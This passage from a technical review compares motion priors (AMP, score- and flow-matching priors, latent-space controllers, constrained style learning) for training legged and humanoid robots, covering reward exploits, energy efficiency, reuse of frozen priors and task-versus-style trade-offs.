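The dog clips ruled out vibration only because dogs don't move that way. As with the recorded pitch in *DeepMimic*, nobody had to foresee the exploit, but the clips don't rule out exploits that look like normal dog movement. For example, if the simulator underestimated how much the feet slip, a normal-looking trot could reach the commanded speed in simulation and fall short on a real floor. The discriminator would score it as a trot, so the style reward would do nothing to correct it.

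### From the simulator to the real robot

On the real A1, the policy trained with the prior followed changing speed commands and steered through a course with sharp turns. It moved at speeds that did not appear in the clips. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, it switched from a pace, in which the legs on one side swing together, to a canter in which all four feet briefly left the ground.

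Domain randomisation, as well as the prior, contributed to this transfer. It varies the simulator's physics during training so that a policy can't depend on one exact setting. Escontrela and colleagues varied the friction of the ground, added or removed up to a kilogram of mass, changed the strength of the motor control by up to 15% and gave the robot sudden pushes. Domain randomisation itself helps stop a policy from exploiting simulator errors, and every humanoid study discussed below that ran its policy on a real robot used it too.

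### Whether the dog explains the saving

Escontrela and colleagues attribute the low energy use to the policy's changes of gait and to evolution, which has made dogs efficient walkers. They did not test this explanation, for instance by training on clips of a less efficient animal.

Efficient gaits can also emerge without recordings. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained four-legged robots to minimise mechanical energy. On flat ground the robots developed gaits like those of horses and sheep, and on rough ground they took irregular steps. The hand-written reward for the A1 penalised torque with a weight of only 0.00001, so a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap with the prior.

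Raising an energy penalty to stop one exploit can create another. Schperberg, Menner and Di Cairano (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots*, point out that a robot with a large energy penalty may fail to follow its speed commands or not move at all, since standing still uses little energy.

Schperberg and colleagues' own experiments, also on the A1, give a reason to doubt the evolutionary explanation. A policy that imitated dog motion did worse at nearly all speeds than one trained by reinforcement learning without motion data. They suggest that animal movement may be a poor fit for a robot with only three joints per leg. However, their imitating policy tracked clips instead of using AMP. Its reward also lacked the smoothness terms that the other policy had, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dog data.

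At low speeds, the team's own planner was more efficient than either policy. It moves a foot only when that foot leaves an ellipse on the ground beneath the hip. At low to medium speeds, its cost of transport was 50.4% lower than that of the policy without motion data. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) reports reductions of up to 32% against its baselines from a reward based on how well the robot softens impacts. Recorded movement is therefore one of several sources of efficiency, and probably not the best one for a designer who cares only about energy.

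### Adding a prior to a hand-written reward

Humanoid researchers now mostly combine a prior with hand-written terms, which changes what an experiment can show. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) make the most careful comparison in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, on a reward with 14 hand-written terms, including an energy penalty. They then added an AMP prior learned from 127 clips of people walking, about 14 minutes in total.

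The prior had a weight of 0.1 and the other terms together had 0.9. The prior used for the A1 had a weight of 0.65, but the task rewards in the two studies have different scales, so the weights don't show which prior had more influence.

The team also tested a training curriculum inspired by passive walkers, simple machines that walk down a gentle slope without motors. Early in training, the simulator tilted gravity by up to 5 degrees, as if the robot were going downhill, and extra reward terms encouraged steady progress and discouraged unnecessary motor work. All of this faded out well before training ended. With and without the prior, and with and without the curriculum, there were four conditions. The team trained three policies in each, from different random starting points. These are the averages for forward walking:

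| Training | Cost of transport | Speed error (m/s) | Episodes stuck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written terms only | 0.564 | 0.110 | 0.02 |
| With curriculum | 0.543 | 0.118 | 0.07 |
| With prior | 0.498 | 0.256 | 15.95 |
| With both | 0.459 | 0.244 | 4.60 |

Choi and colleagues counted the work motors do in braking as well as in driving movement, so these figures are not comparable with those for the A1. They compared policies at equal actual speeds, because the robots with the prior walked more slowly (0.86 to 1.00 metres per second) than the others (about 1.23).

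The robot trained on hand-written reward terms alone already walked properly, so the study tests what a prior adds once other terms have dealt with the obvious exploits, not whether a prior can remove one. The prior reduced the cost of transport by 11.7% on average, but the reduction varied a good deal between policies. The error in following speed commands more than doubled, and the robot failed to make progress in 16% of episodes. The energy figures exclude episodes in which the robot travelled less than half a metre, which favours the condition in which it got stuck most often.

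Adding the curriculum to the prior cut the stuck rate to 4.6% and brought the total energy saving to 18.7%. Choi and colleagues think the early reward for steady progress may have prevented some of the stalling. A designer who adds a prior to get a better gait may therefore need another term to keep the robot moving.

The prior changed how the robot walked. With it, the ankles supplied 10.8% of the positive work done by the ankles, knees and hips in moving the legs forwards and backwards, up from 5.4% without it. They did most of this work in a push just before the foot left the ground. The knees' share fell from 30.9% to 17.4%, close to the 14% to 17% measured in people. But human ankles supply 40% to 50%, helped by energy-storing tendons that the robot lacks. The prior compares positions and velocities but not the work done by the motors, so a robot can move much as a person does and still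 use energy quite differently.

On the real G1, at a forward command of 1.2 metres per second, the prior lowered the cost of transport from 0.581 to 0.521 without the curriculum and from 0.555 to 0.436 with it. This evidence is more limited than the simulation results, because the team ran one policy per condition and made only two to six passes in each direction. All four policies walked, including the two without a prior, so hand-written reward terms and domain randomisation were enough to transfer a walking policy from simulation to this robot. The prior gave the robot a more upright posture, straighter knees and a more natural arm swing.

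### Sideways steps and rough ground

The clips for the G1 contained only forward walking. In simulation, the policies trained with the prior but without the curriculum followed purely sideways commands poorly. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a study on the full-sized humanoid TOCABI, describes this as a general weakness of AMP, arguing that policies trained on limited reference data often fail to step sideways stably or cope with rough terrain.

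Shen and colleagues found the opposite on rough terrain, where their *DAMP* robot did worse when they removed the prior and kept the hand-written reward terms. Their simulator moves the robot to harder terrain when the robot covers more than half of the required distance and to easier terrain when it covers less. Without the prior, the average terrain level the robot reached fell from 5.76 to 4.74 on stairs, from 5.84 to 4.89 on slopes and from 5.89 to 4.32 on ground with kerbs and loose stones. The limit described in the TOCABI study therefore depends on the clips and on the rest of the reward.

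Without the prior, Shen and colleagues' real robot, a 1.2-metre humanoid called the N2, still crossed much of the terrain, but on the hardest ground it swayed, lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles. The hand-written reward may have caused this. Its largest positive weight, 3.0, was on a term for the time each foot spends in the air, and lifting the legs high is one way to increase that time. If that is the cause, the prior was suppressing an exploit of a style term, much as it suppressed an exploit of the speed term on the A1. The team did not test this explanation. They found that training without the prior was more sensitive to the reward weights and took longer to tune, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

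### Robots that walk with a prior and safety terms

A robot that walks after training with a motion prior shows that the method works on hardware, but finding out what the prior contributed requires also training the robot without it. In an early example, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used AMP to train Adam, a humanoid 1.6 metres tall, in *Whole-body Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Human Reference*. Adam walked with straight knees and rolled from heel to toe. Its reward also had terms for the timing, speed, height and symmetry of its steps, and eight more for smoothness and safety, and the team did not test training without the prior. The human clips are still the likely source of the straight knees, because none of the listed terms directly rewards them and the prior also straightened the G1's knees.

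Cosmo, a robot built to play a film character, shows more clearly where a prior stops helping. Its head accounts for 4 of its 25 kilograms, and its protective shells restrict its movement and break easily. When it moves its arms, its centre of mass shifts by up to 30 millimetres, five times as far as in a conventional humanoid making the same movements. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) used an AMP prior in every version of the system, so its comparisons show what can go wrong with a prior but not what would happen without one.

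The clips included a standing pose, human walking at fixed speeds, and recordings of Cosmo itself under a conventional controller, which covered slower speeds. When the team left out the recordings of Cosmo, the robot took rapid, ineffective steps and hardly lifted its feet. This resembles the A1's vibration, and it happened with the prior switched on. Without examples of how to speed up from a standstill, the prior did not produce a proper gait. When the team left out the standing pose instead, the robot nearly jumped as it started to walk.

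The prior did not protect the hardware either. The team kept the prior but removed the hand-written term for foot height in one test and for stumbling in another. Both times, the robot stepped faster and hit the ground with spikes of force that could have damaged it. Some clips showed the feet passing through each other because the retargeting software had ignored the robot's shells.

The team also tried several weights for the style reward. Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.9 made the movement more like the clips and lowered the safety score from 0.720 to 0.679. That drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence of a trade-off. The weight on the safety terms mattered more. Policies trained with a weight of 0.4 on those terms scored about 0.70, and policies trained with 0.2 scored about 0.57.

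With all the terms in place, the real Cosmo walked with a human-like swing of the shoulders and kept its motor torques within safe limits. When someone pushed it while it was standing, it steadied itself within two seconds.

Even researchers who rely mainly on the prior keep some protective reward terms. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies for a real robot in *PDM*, they added penalties for abrupt actions, high torques and joints at their limits to the very simple task rewards. Engineers can list these dangers in advance, and a direct penalty guards against them more reliably than demonstration clips that happen not to contain them.

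## Can one learned prior be reused for new tasks?

Designers can reuse some motion priors for new tasks, but not an ordinary AMP discriminator. When Cheng and colleagues froze a discriminator and trained a new policy against it, the robot moved no more like the recordings than a robot trained without a style reward. Priors built from generative models, which learn from the recordings alone, have worked much better when reused. Another approach places a trained controller between the policy and the joints. The controller limits the movements the policy can produce, so this approach can work without a style reward.

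If a prior could be reused, designers would not have to train a new discriminator for every policy. They could also delete the motion clips after training and freezing the prior, which would help if the data are private. The reward for a given movement would stay the same while a policy trains.

### Why a frozen discriminator fails

A discriminator learns to separate the recordings from one policy's movement. For a transition that appears in neither, $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{policy}}$ are both zero, so the loss does not constrain the score and the network's output is arbitrary. A new policy makes many such transitions, especially at the start, when it mostly flails and falls. The old discriminator also trained on flailing early on, but its replay buffer held only recent movement, so by the end it was learning from the small errors of a policy that already moved well.

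While the policy and discriminator train together, the discriminator's mistaken scores are soon corrected. A frozen discriminator keeps its mistakes, so training pushes the policy towards any motion that the discriminator scores too highly. Suppose a stiff, leaning shuffle scores 1. It then earns the full style reward of 1 at every step, more than the 0.75 that a perfect match with the clips earns against the best possible discriminator.

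Cheng and colleagues tested reuse with a single running sequence from LAFAN1. They trained some AMP policies to reach goal positions and others to follow steering commands, then froze each task's final discriminator and used it to train policies for the other task. With the frozen discriminators, the Fréchet distance rose from 1.91 to 316 for goal reaching and from 2.24 to 253 for steering. Policies trained with no style reward had lower distances, 233 and 193 respectively. Results varied too widely across the three frozen-discriminator runs on each task to show that a frozen discriminator is worse than none, but it clearly did not help.

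A frozen discriminator can fail even when the task stays the same. In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoids to walk to a target in 12 styles, such as a zombie's shamble or a walk with arms spread like an aeroplane. They then froze each style's discriminator and used it to train a new policy on the same task in the same style. A separate classifier, which no policy trained against, recognised the intended style 96.2% of the time when the discriminator had trained alongside the policy and 20.5% when it was frozen. The frozen discriminator's accuracy also dropped as the new policy trained, which they interpret as a sign that the policy was exploiting the discriminator's errors.

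For several styles, each run seems to have either succeeded or failed completely. The frozen discriminator for the chicken walk produced the right style 31% of the time on average, with a spread of 53 percentage points between runs, which is what one success and two complete failures would give. The zombie figures fit two successes and one failure. So a frozen discriminator sometimes works, but a designer can't rely on it.

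In Mu and colleagues' experiments, freezing the discriminator often hurt task performance too. Steering policies earned 0.24 of the maximum task return when the discriminator was frozen and 0.63 when it kept training. Cheng and colleagues found no such loss, perhaps because the two teams combined the rewards differently. Cheng's team multiplied the task and style rewards, so a policy that ignored the task earned very little. Mu's team added them, so a policy could earn an inflated style reward without doing the task.

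### Scoring movement by predicting noise

Mu and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from examples. Their score-matching motion prior (SMP) uses this ability to measure how much a movement resembles the recordings.

Let $x$ be a window of ten successive frames of movement, written as a list of numbers. The program mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

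$$x_i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_i}\, \epsilon$$

The index $i$ is the noise level, from 1 to 50, and $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the level rises. During pretraining, $x$ always comes from the recordings, and the network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_i$. The team then freezes it. When a policy trains, the program takes the character's latest ten frames, adds noise that it has just drawn and compares the network's prediction $\hat\epsilon_i$ with the true noise. The style reward is

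$$r^S = \exp\left(-\frac{w}{|K|} \sum_{i \in K} \|\hat\epsilon_i - \epsilon_i\|^2\right)$$

where $K$ is a small set of noise levels and $w$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows.

A toy example shows why a bad movement leads to a bad prediction. Suppose a movement is a single number and every recording has the value 0.2. The policy produces 0.6, the noise is 0.4 and $\bar\alpha_i$ is 0.5. The noisy value is $0.707 \times 0.6 + 0.707 \times 0.4$, or 0.707. A perfectly trained network computes the noise as if the clean value were 0.2, because it was trained only on noisy versions of 0.2. It therefore predicts $(0.707 - 0.707 \times 0.2)/0.707$, which is 0.8. The true noise was 0.4, so the squared error is 0.16. If the policy had produced 0.2, the error would have been 0 and the reward 1.

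The prediction error is a disguised distance between the policy's movement and a corrected version of it. From the predicted noise, one can work out the clean movement $\hat x_i$ that the prediction implies, which is 0.2 in the example. Cheng and colleagues show that

$$\|\hat\epsilon_i - \epsilon_i\|^2 = \frac{\bar\alpha_i}{1-\bar\alpha_i}\, \|\hat x_i - x\|^2$$

The reward therefore resembles motion tracking, except that the network generates the reference from the character's own movement and nobody selects a clip.

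Adding noise makes the frozen network usable on unfamiliar movement. With enough noise, a fall and a recorded walk look much alike, and the noisy fall resembles inputs the network was trained on. But heavy noise also hides small faults, so the network can correct only the general shape of the movement. Light noise leaves the details visible but makes predictions for strange movements less reliable. Mu and colleagues therefore average the errors at three fixed noise levels, 8, 15 and 22.

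Earlier methods of this type drew one level at random for each evaluation, which made the reward erratic. When Mu and colleagues scored the same clip 1,024 times, the variance of the error was 1.14 with random levels and about 0.00001 with the fixed set. Humanoids trained with random levels to copy a backflip tended to stand still or fall backwards.

The size of the error also depends on the noise level. In the toy example, the same mistake gives a squared error of 0.04 when $\bar\alpha_i$ is 0.2 and 0.64 when it is 0.8. The team divides the error at each noise level by its running average so that the lightest noise does not dominate. Without this step, the average tracking error on three acrobatic clips was about three times as large.

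### Projecting movement towards the recordings

Cheng and colleagues' flow-matching motion prior (FMP) goes a step further and generates a full reference window for the policy to match. A flow-matching model learns how to turn random noise into data gradually. Its flow time $\tau$ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is a clean movement. In between, a training example is the mixture

$$x^\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau x$$

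and the network $v$ learns to predict $x - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the movement.

During policy training, the frozen model receives the robot's last ten frames, which cover 0.2 seconds. The program mixes them with noise, as in the formula above, up to a chosen point $\tau_s$ called the projection time. It then moves the mixture back towards clean movement in $N$ small steps:

$$x^{\tau+\Delta\tau} = x^\tau + \Delta\tau\, v(x^\tau, \tau), \qquad \Delta\tau = \frac{1-\tau_s}{N}$$

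The end point $\hat x$ is the reference. In all of the team's experiments, the style reward reduces to

$$r^S = \exp\left(-\kappa\, \frac{e}{\bar e}\right)$$

where $e$ is the mean squared difference between the reference and the robot's actual movement, $\bar e$ is the average of that error during an early phase of training, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the reward falls.

In the toy example, the recordings are all 0.2, the policy produces 0.6 and the noise is 0.4. With the settings that the team used to compare priors, $\tau_s = 0.5$ and $N = 4$, the mixture starts at $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$. The model predicts a velocity of $(0.2 - 0.5)/0.5 = -0.6$. Four steps of length 0.125 take the value from 0.5 to 0.425, 0.35, 0.275 and then 0.2, which is the reference. The policy's output differs from the reference by 0.4, so the squared error $e$ is 0.16. If the early average error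 is also 0.16, then with $\kappa = 6$ the reward is 0.002. A policy that improves to 0.3 has an error of 0.01 and a reward of 0.69.

Real recordings contain many movements, so the reference depends on the projection time, which sets how much noise the program mixes into the robot's own movement. When this value is close to 1, the program adds hardly any noise, so the reference nearly equals the robot's movement and the reward is high whatever the robot does. When it is close to 0, the reference is a natural movement unrelated to the current one. The team chose values between 0.4 and 0.8 and had to tune them for each task.

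The team tested the projection on damaged movements. The projection removed random jitter almost completely. It also brought movements exaggerated threefold and movements of a falling robot closer to the recordings, but not as close as the jittery ones. The reference for a badly wrong movement is therefore better than the movement itself, but may not be natural.

The two methods also handle ambiguity differently. An ideal single-step estimate, as in SMP, is the average of all recorded movements that could have produced the noisy window. For a tennis player, that might be a blend of a forehand and a backhand that nobody would play. FMP instead takes repeated steps that lead to one particular movement, which serves as the reference. Designers can inspect this reference and apply the reward to only part of the body.

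### How the frozen generative priors perform

Cheng and colleagues trained one SMP and one FMP on the running sequence and used each for both goal reaching and steering. With SMP, the Fréchet distance from the recordings was 5.84 in goal reaching and 4.11 in steering. With FMP, it was 5.42 and 4.04, and the differences between the two priors are smaller than the variation between runs. AMP, which trains a discriminator alongside each policy, came closer to the recordings, at 1.91 and 2.24. The reused priors therefore produced motion about three times as far from the recordings as AMP's in goal reaching and nearly twice as far in steering, but still more than 30 times closer than motion trained with no style reward.

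These distances compare poses at single moments. They include the positions of the joints, hands and feet, but not their velocities, so a robot that moved jerkily through natural poses could still get a good result.

Mu and colleagues compared SMP with AMP on several tasks. The table gives each policy's task return as a share of the maximum, so it measures success at the task, not naturalness.

| Task | No prior | AMP | Frozen AMP | SMP |
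|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.901 | 0.634 | 0.243 | 0.914 |
| Reaching a location | 0.615 | 0.737 | 0.101 | 0.793 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.204 | 0.733 |
| Matching a speed | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.158 | 0.918 |

The first three tasks all used a single SMP trained on running clips. In the dodging task, the character had less than half a second to react and learned to jump out of the way, a motion that was not in any of the clips. The prior for the speed task was trained on just three seconds of walking, jogging and running.

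The comparison is not entirely even, because Mu and colleagues weighted AMP's task and style rewards equally throughout but chose SMP's weights separately for each task. For dodging, they weighted SMP's style reward twice as heavily as its task reward. For steering, both methods used equal weights, so SMP's advantage there is better evidence. When the policies only had to copy single clips, AMP and SMP had the same average error.

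One frozen model can also cover many styles. Mu and colleagues trained an SMP on 20 hours of recordings in 100 styles and selected a style by giving the network its label. Over the 12 styles described above, the classifier recognised the intended style 96.2% of the time, the same as for AMP, which had needed a separate discriminator for each style. The team also combined the predictions for two styles, one for the upper body and one for the lower, to train a character to walk with outstretched arms and high knees, a combination that appeared in none of the recordings.

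Policies trained with SMP are still prone to mode collapse, especially when the dataset is large. This is partly because the frozen prior, unlike AMP's discriminator, scores each window without regard to how often the policy has produced similar ones, so a policy can keep earning a high reward by repeating one recorded movement. Training is also slower with SMP. One policy took 11.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for AMP, though SMP's network covered 100 styles and AMP's covered only one.

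### Restricting the available movements

A latent-space prior restricts the joint commands a policy can produce, whereas the priors so far allow any command and reward natural results. Designers first train a low-level controller on the recordings. It takes the body's state and a code $z$, a short list of numbers, and outputs joint commands. Different codes produce different movements, such as a walk or a sword swing. For each new task, designers then freeze the low-level controller and train a high-level policy to choose the codes.

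This restriction also applies after training, because the low-level controller still runs whenever the character moves. A style reward, by contrast, shapes the policy only during training.

AMP's developers compared their method with this approach in 2021. They trained a low-level controller to track the same clips and then trained high-level policies on the task reward alone. Both methods produced much more lifelike movement than training without recordings, and they performed about equally well on the tasks. The latent-space policies learned the tasks faster because even the poor codes they chose early in training produced coordinated movement. But training the low-level controller had already taken 300 million steps, as many as the longest AMP runs. The latent-space policies could also produce unnatural movement, because nothing made the high-level policy choose codes in the patterns the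 low-level controller had encountered in training.

*ASE* (2022) addressed some of these problems by training the low-level controller with a discriminator. Its reward was

$$r = -\log(1 - D(s,s')) + \beta \log q(z \mid s,s')$$

The first term is GAIL's reward for movement that resembles the recordings. The second uses another network, $q$, to estimate which code produced the movement. This term is larger when the code is easy to identify, which encourages the controller to give each code a distinct movement. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the second term counts. A further training term penalised the controller for acting similarly for very different codes.

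The low-level controller trained for the equivalent of ten years on 187 clips of walking, running and gladiator-style fighting, which total about 30 minutes. Without the training terms that encourage distinct and varied movement, many of its codes led to idle standing, and the average return on a task of hitting a target with a sword fell from 0.82 to 0.21.

Every code in *ASE* has a length of 1, so the high-level policy can't give the controller an extreme value that was absent from training. But the policy selects a new code six times a second, and if successive codes differ sharply, the character jitters as it keeps switching between movements, even if the controller produces natural movement for each code on its own.

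To fix this, the team froze the discriminator that had trained with the low-level controller and used it to add a style reward. This kind of reuse failed for Cheng and Mu and their colleagues, but the *ASE* team found that it largely worked, probably because the low-level controller could not produce most of the strange movements that a frozen discriminator might score too highly. In the failed tests, the policy controlled the joints directly.

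Restricting the movements modestly reduced performance on most tasks. Policies trained from scratch, without the low-level controller, scored slightly higher than *ASE* at matching a speed, steering, and striking a target, and much higher at moving to a location (0.67 against 0.45). They often achieved this by moving unnaturally. *ASE* scored higher at reaching a point with the tip of the sword (0.75 against 0.56).

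Some later systems build the low-level controller from motion tracking. Cheng and colleagues describe MaskedMimic (2024) as distilling a tracking policy into a controller that accepts partial goals, so a designer can specify part of a movement without supplying a complete reference motion.

Frozen controllers can also fail in unfamiliar states. *MaskAdapt* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a second policy that adds corrections to a frozen controller's commands, for example to make a walking character rotate its arms. The paper reports that earlier systems of this kind often became unstable because the corrections put the body into states the controller had never encountered. *MaskAdapt* therefore hides the state of randomly chosen body parts while training the controller, and penalises the KL divergence between its actions with full and with partial information. This makes the controller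 depend less on the parts that the second policy will change. When adding recorded movements, *MaskAdapt* also trains a new discriminator alongside the second policy, because the corrections can take the body beyond what the frozen controller would do.

### Accuracy on ordinary data is not enough

A discriminator, or any other learned model that scores how a movement is done, may be accurate on ordinary movement and still make a poor reward. A model that rates one in ten thousand unnatural movements as natural would be almost perfect on a random sample. But reinforcement learning searches for movements that score well, and if the policy can learn the wrongly rated one, it may do little else. Testing the model on data that no policy has been trained to exploit will not reveal this problem, so the model's robustness to optimisation matters as much as its accuracy.

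Mu and colleagues' style classifier was a more trustworthy measure partly because no policy had been trained to score well on it. If they had used it as a reward, it might have failed as the frozen discriminators did.

The frozen generative priors have held up in ordinary training, including Cheng and colleagues' standard run of about 2.9 billion steps and one of Mu and colleagues' runs of 600 million. Policies trained with each prior also worked on a real Unitree G1. But neither team deliberately searched for unnatural movements that the prior would reward. Cheng and colleagues tested reuse directly on two walking and running tasks and one running sequence, with three runs per task. Mu and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks, including dodging, but still used simulated human movement and standard training algorithms.

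Both teams also kept the policies close to familiar movement in other ways. They started many episodes in states produced by the generative model, so they no longer needed the original clips. Cheng and colleagues added a separate reward term to discourage abrupt changes in the joint commands, so their prior did not have to prevent jitter by itself. In their box-carrying task, they ended an episode whenever the robot's posture or the box's position left the range of the recordings by more than a set margin. They write that the prior's reference is not meaningful outside that range.

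## When the demonstrated manner and the task conflict, which gives way?

A task sometimes requires movement that the clips do not contain, such as running when every clip shows walking. The policy then sacrifices task performance or style, depending on how the designer combined the task and style rewards. The usual rule is a weighted sum, which lets the policy sacrifice either one if that raises the total. Newer rules in robotics mostly protect the task and let the style give way. A safety constraint, however, must take priority over the task, and a separate line of research covers how to learn such constraints from demonstrations.

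### When the clips do not cover the task

In *AMP*, Peng and colleagues tested how the choice of clips limits performance. A simulated humanoid had to move in a given direction at speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. With a mix of walking, jogging and running clips, it earned 0.90 of the maximum task return. With walking clips alone it earned 0.46, because it kept walking when the target speed required running. With running clips alone it earned 0.63, because it could not match the slower target speeds.

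The figure of 0.46 is about what a policy would score if it ignored the commanded speed. The task reward is again $\exp(-0.25\,(v^* - v)^2)$, so a character that always moved at 1 metre per second would average 0.44 over the range of commanded speeds.

The same team also trained the humanoid to shamble like a zombie and to walk stealthily, and it earned returns of 0.94 and 0.89. But they had fixed the commanded speed at 1 metre per second for these slow styles, which removed the conflict. On other tasks, the return was lower with the zombie clip than with the mixed clips, falling from 0.63 to 0.50 for reaching a location and from 0.78 to 0.60 for dribbling a football.

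Some designers respond by leaving out the prior for certain movements. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a legs-only robot with 12 motorised joints. They used AMP for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, but not for running or jumping. They argue that a prior stabilises regular, moderate movements but restricts explosive ones, because the discriminator penalises the large joint movements that speed and height require. All five gaits worked on the real robot, with estimated success rates from 83% for jumping to 97% for goose-stepping.

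Wu and colleagues give weak evidence for using adversarial motion priors (AMP) for some gaits and not others. The abstract reports that selective use of AMP outperformed using it for every gait, but the results include no policy for running or jumping with AMP. The only comparison is between goose-stepping with AMP and jumping without it, so any difference could come from the gait or the prior. They predict, but don't test, that a robot trained to run with AMP would probably settle into something like a fast walk. Peng and colleagues' humanoid reached about 4.5 metres per second with AMP when its clips included running, so the restriction may come from the clips and not from the method. Wu and colleagues' running and jumping policies also followed hand-written joint trajectories, so the robot was not free to choose its manner even without AMP.

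### The price of abandoning the style

A weighted sum sets a price on the style. With equal weights of 0.5, a policy that matches the clips earns 0.375 per step from the style term, since a perfect match has a style reward of 0.75. A policy that gives up the style entirely loses this amount, so it comes out ahead if its weighted task reward rises by more than 0.375. More generally, abandoning the style pays when

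$$w^G\, \Delta r^G > 0.75\, w^S$$

where $\Delta r^G$ is the gain in the unweighted task reward.

By this calculation, the humanoid with only walking clips should have switched to running at high commanded speeds. At a command of 5 metres per second, walking at 1 metre per second earns 0.009 from the task and 0.375 from the style, or 0.384 in total. Running at the right speed in a style unlike any clip would earn 0.5. The two rewards are equal at a command of about 3.4 metres per second, yet the trained policies kept walking at higher commanded speeds.

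The shape of the task reward may explain this. If the character speeds up from 1 to 2 metres per second, its weighted task reward rises by only 0.044, because it is still far from the target. A hurried, unnatural walk could easily lose more than that in style reward. The policy would have to pass through several such stages of lower total reward before it reached a run, and would probably fall often on the way. The trade-off between task and style reward determines which finished policy scores higher, but training may never find that policy. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

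How readily a policy abandons the style also depends on the scale of the task reward. Doubling every task term without changing the weights doubles the task reward a policy can gain by abandoning the style. A style weight from one system is therefore little guide to the right weight in another, and designers usually find it by trial and error. *Manipulate as Human* (2025), which applies AMP to robot arms, reports that its designers adjusted the proportion of style to task reward by hand before training. *T-GMP* balances four weighted groups of terms: task, smoothness, style and foot placement.

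### Multiplying the rewards

For walking tasks, Cheng and colleagues multiply the rewards in *FMP*:

$$r = r^G \left(\beta + (1-\beta)\, r^S\right) r^{\text{reg}}$$

The last factor discourages abrupt changes in the joint commands. The floor $\beta$ limits how much of the task reward a policy can lose by moving unnaturally. Without it, a policy early in training would earn almost nothing for progress on the task, because its movements are still far from the recordings.

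Suppose the floor is 0.2. Leaving out the last factor, a movement with a style reward of 0.75 keeps 80% of its task reward, and a movement with no style reward keeps 20%. Abandoning the style then raises the total reward only if it makes the task reward more than four times as large. Since the task reward can't exceed 1, this is impossible when the natural movement already gets a task reward of more than 0.25. The equally weighted sum has the same threshold. The two rules differ more for a character that moves naturally and ignores the task, which gets 0.375 per step from the sum and nothing from the product.

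### Separate critics

For carrying a box and playing tennis, Cheng and colleagues use a separate critic for each reward. A critic is another name for a value function, and the advantage is how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. The program standardises the advantages for the task, smoothness and style, so that each has a similar spread, and then adds them:

$$A = \lambda_{\text{task}} A_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}} A_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_{\text{style}} A_{\text{style}}$$

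Standardising the advantages helps when one reward is much rarer than another. In tennis, the reward for hitting the ball is above zero only within about a tenth of a second of contact, while the style reward arrives at every step. If the rewards were simply added together, their weights would have to correct for that difference as well as reflect each reward's importance. With standardised advantages, the weights mainly reflect importance.

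Using separate critics for task and style does not give either one priority. With equal weights, training discourages an action that is one standard deviation better than expected for the task but two worse for the style. The designer still decides how much one counts against the other, though in units that carry over better from one task to another.

### Guaranteeing a share of the task performance

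Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, replace the exchange rate with a minimum. Their method, ConsMimic, looks for the best style among policies that keep a given share $\alpha$ of the best task performance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; v^S(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^G(\pi) \ge \alpha\, v^{G*}$$

Here $v^S$ and $v^G$ are the expected style and task returns, and $v^{G*}$ is the best achievable task return.

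A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the minimum. It is a weight that the program adjusts during training, raising it when task performance is below the threshold and lowering it when performance is above. The program combines the standardised advantages from two critics as

$$A = \sigma(\lambda)\, A^G + (1 - \sigma(\lambda))\, A^S$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The two sides count equally when $\lambda$ is 0, and the task has 88% of the weight when $\lambda$ is 2. The equations do not allow a negative $\lambda$, so as written the task never has less than half of the weight.

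Nobody knows the best achievable return in advance, so the team first trains the policy on the task alone until it stops improving, and uses its average return as the initial $v^{G*}$. If that return is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the threshold is 90, so adding the style may lower the return by up to 10. If imitation later helps the policy reach 110, the threshold rises to 99.

The ConsMimic experiments used demonstrations that fitted the tasks badly. A robot arm had to reach a target efficiently after seeing demonstrations that followed a wavy path. The four-legged ANYmal had to move sideways using clips that mostly showed forward trotting, and the humanoid GR1 had to cross stairs and stepping stones using clips recorded on flat ground. With a fixed style weight of 0.5, GR1 imitated the clips well but failed on the stairs and stepping stones. ConsMimic did the tasks about as well as policies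 trained on the task alone, and imitated the demonstrations better than any other method that could do the tasks.

The share $\alpha$ worked as intended on the arm. With $\alpha$ at 1.0, the arm ignored the demonstrated path and went straight to the target. At 0.9 it kept some of the wave, and at 0.8 it followed the demonstration fully while still meeting the threshold. A designer still has to choose $\alpha$, but its value has a clear meaning, unlike a style weight.

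The evidence from hardware is less clear. When a real ANYmal ran back and forth eight times at 2 metres per second, mechanical work fell from 1,337 joules with training on the task alone to 1,143 joules with a motion prior. The standard deviations were 515 and 450 joules, so the difference of 194 joules could be due to chance.

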